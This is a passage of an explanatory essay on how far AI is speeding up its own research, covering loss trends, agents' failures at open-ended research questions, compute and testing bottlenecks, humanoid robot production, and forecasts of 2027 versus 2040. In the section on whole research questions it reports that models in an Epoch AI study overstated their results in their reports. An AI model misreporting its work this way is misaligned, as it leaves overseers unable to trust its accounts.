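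This may have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president then described a new model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people had done most of the work, and OpenAI also had spare computing power to train larger models. The record fits this account, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also mentions Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

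Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into the abilities that matter here. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due mostly to reinforcement learning, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. The loss figures therefore add only a little to the case from Anthropic, which rests on capability scores.

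### When agents get a whole research question

Agents do badly when they have to come up with research ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After running experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the paper.

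In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

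The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were poor. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They spent less than half of the $3,000.

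Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI model had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. However, a second model, using different software on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Even where AI agents beat people, they seem to do it without new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete on a task with a measurable score and no internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning techniques resembled published ones.

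These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August, but OpenAI says that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. The companies have since replaced the models used in the tests, so the results are much better evidence about who led AI research in mid-2026 than about who will lead it in 2028.

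### Bottlenecks within research

Research involves many tasks, so weak links can hold it back too. Ben Jones, the economist who reviewed Davidson's work, examined this in 2025. In his framework, the gain from AI depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest. If a researcher spends a fifth of her time deciding what to try, and AI does everything else instantly, she can finish at most five times as many projects. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its own staff's time and become the important bottlenecks.

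Computing power is the other likely bottleneck, since testing most AI ideas requires training a model. Cotra's estimate assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers' work and experiments is 1. If σ were 0.5 and the two still mattered equally, even unlimited research work would only double the rate at which researchers find better methods. At 0.3, it would raise the rate by about a third. Both increases fall short of METR's central estimate, which requires methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

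So if the central estimate is right, either the bottleneck within AI research must be weaker than σ = 0.5 implies, or AI must be helping researchers learn more from each experiment. That would matter because Jones and Tonetti put σ for the whole economy at about 0.3. But neither explanation is needed if the true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range. A pace only 1.3 times as fast would require methods to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible even at σ = 0.5.

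METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is believable for computing power, because the amount of AI computing capacity that the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year is also short compared with the decades that growth forecasts cover.

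### Which limits faster research would reach

AI research has sped up most where trials are cheap and a computer can score them. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. In May 2025 the best model made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. Research on the three limits varies widely in how cheap its trials are and how easily a computer can score them. The times in the table are rough.

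| Ability | What it takes to test an improvement | Time until the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing long computer tasks | computing power and an automatic test | minutes to days |
| Choosing worthwhile projects | expert scores, or the project's outcome | days for scores, up to years for outcomes |
| Recalling facts about a customer | real or invented conversations | hours |
| Learning a skill through practice | repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task | hours if a computer can score it |
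| Handling objects | simulation, then real robots and parts | hours in simulation, weeks or months on robots |
| Keeping a client's trust | contact with real people | months or years |

AI is most likely to improve quickly at long computer tasks. They require only computers, and AI companies have a strong reason to work on them because their research consists largely of such tasks. Anthropic reported that the success rate on its hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. An agent that finishes more of these tasks also helps researchers build the next one. AI's judgement may improve more slowly because it is harder to score.

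Research could probably fix the memory failures in which an assistant overlooks a doorbell or an old phone number, because in a day a team could test hundreds of ways to store and find notes. Learning a skill through practice has proved harder. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. It gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes, but their scores hardly improved and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The test did not include the newest models. But automated researchers would have everything they need to work on the problem, because a game has a score and needs no robots or clients.

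Research may be slower to improve an AI's ability to keep people's trust. If it takes a year to see whether clients still rely on an AI adviser, a company can test ten designs at once, but it must still wait a year before using the results to start a second round. It could train models on simulated clients in the meantime, but the resulting adviser might please only simulated clients. Very little of the economy would stop for lack of this ability, however, so the delay does little to weaken forecasts of fast growth.

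Physical skill is hard to improve because it is slow to test, and this matters because a large part of the economy depends on it. Suppose that developing a better robot hand takes a year, with four months of design and programming and eight months of building it, wearing it out and repairing it. If AI made the design and programming ten times as fast, the project would still take almost eight and a half months. A company could buy more robots and run many trials at once, but that requires money as well as thought, and it would still take a year to find out that a part fails after a year of use.

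Better algorithms could save time by reducing the need for real-world trials. If automated researchers found a way for robots to learn from as little experience as a child does, the robot data gap would shrink without anyone collecting the missing data. This is the best reason to think that faster software research would improve robots' physical skills. But no one has such a method yet, and researchers would have to test candidates on real robots to know whether they worked.

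Progress can also speed up in one area without speeding up in others. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the time when developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and models began to reason at length before answering. It found one in three of its four measures. The exception was a measure built from unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this was because developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions. Progress in robotics could lag for the same reason.

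### How fast solutions could spread

Firms can change their habits quickly when the benefit of new software is obvious. In January 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at public prices. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But these researchers build AI, work entirely on computers and need nobody's permission to change how they work. A hospital or a heating firm has to consider patients, licences, insurers and decades-old equipment.

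Manufacturers shipped about 50,000 humanoid robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026. A fleet of that size has to double about 14 times to reach a billion, so how soon it gets there depends mainly on the doubling time.

| Time for the fleet to double | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 years |
| 9 months | 11 years |
| 2 years | 29 years |

New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, with enormous investment and a mature chip industry behind it. Robots could spread faster if manufacturers converted existing factories. Carmakers already build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, each much heavier than a humanoid. AI could also help design the factories, and robots could staff them, so a growing number of robots could build new ones faster. But new plants need motors, metals, machine tools, power and building permits, and a shortage of any of these would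 slow that growth. Even if AI solved the software problems in robotics, it could still take most of a decade to have much effect on physical work.

### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over its own development very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters say that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until recently, even the member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

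They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment. By their reading, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But the new forecast depends heavily on the estimate of 1.7, which could be far too high, and progress had so far been slower than in the group's scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

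Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, had explained why. It argued that research effort can't advance AI far without more computing power and data, and that AI still lacked many abilities that ordinary work requires.

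The 2027 and 2040 dates differ partly because they are forecasts of different things. The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which doesn't need to do physical work, and the 2040 date is for full automation, which includes jobs like the heating engineer's. If AI solved the software side of robotics by the end of 2027 and building a billion robots then took 11 years, full automation would arrive around 2039, so someone could accept both dates.

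The disagreement about an intelligence explosion is mostly about whether AI's speed-up of research compounds. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from that figure, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. Suppose the same rule applied to research as a whole, which started at 1.7 times its old pace, and the excess of 0.7 doubled every six months. Three years would then bring about 35 years of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7 because experiments and data had become the bottleneck, three years would bring only about five.

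METR's assessment makes compounding seem more likely, because it suggests that more research work still produces a lot of progress even without faster growth in computing power. It can't show how long that will last. In the first few doublings, AI mostly takes over programming, debugging and running experiments, where it is already strong. Later doublings would require it to choose the experiments as well, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do well.
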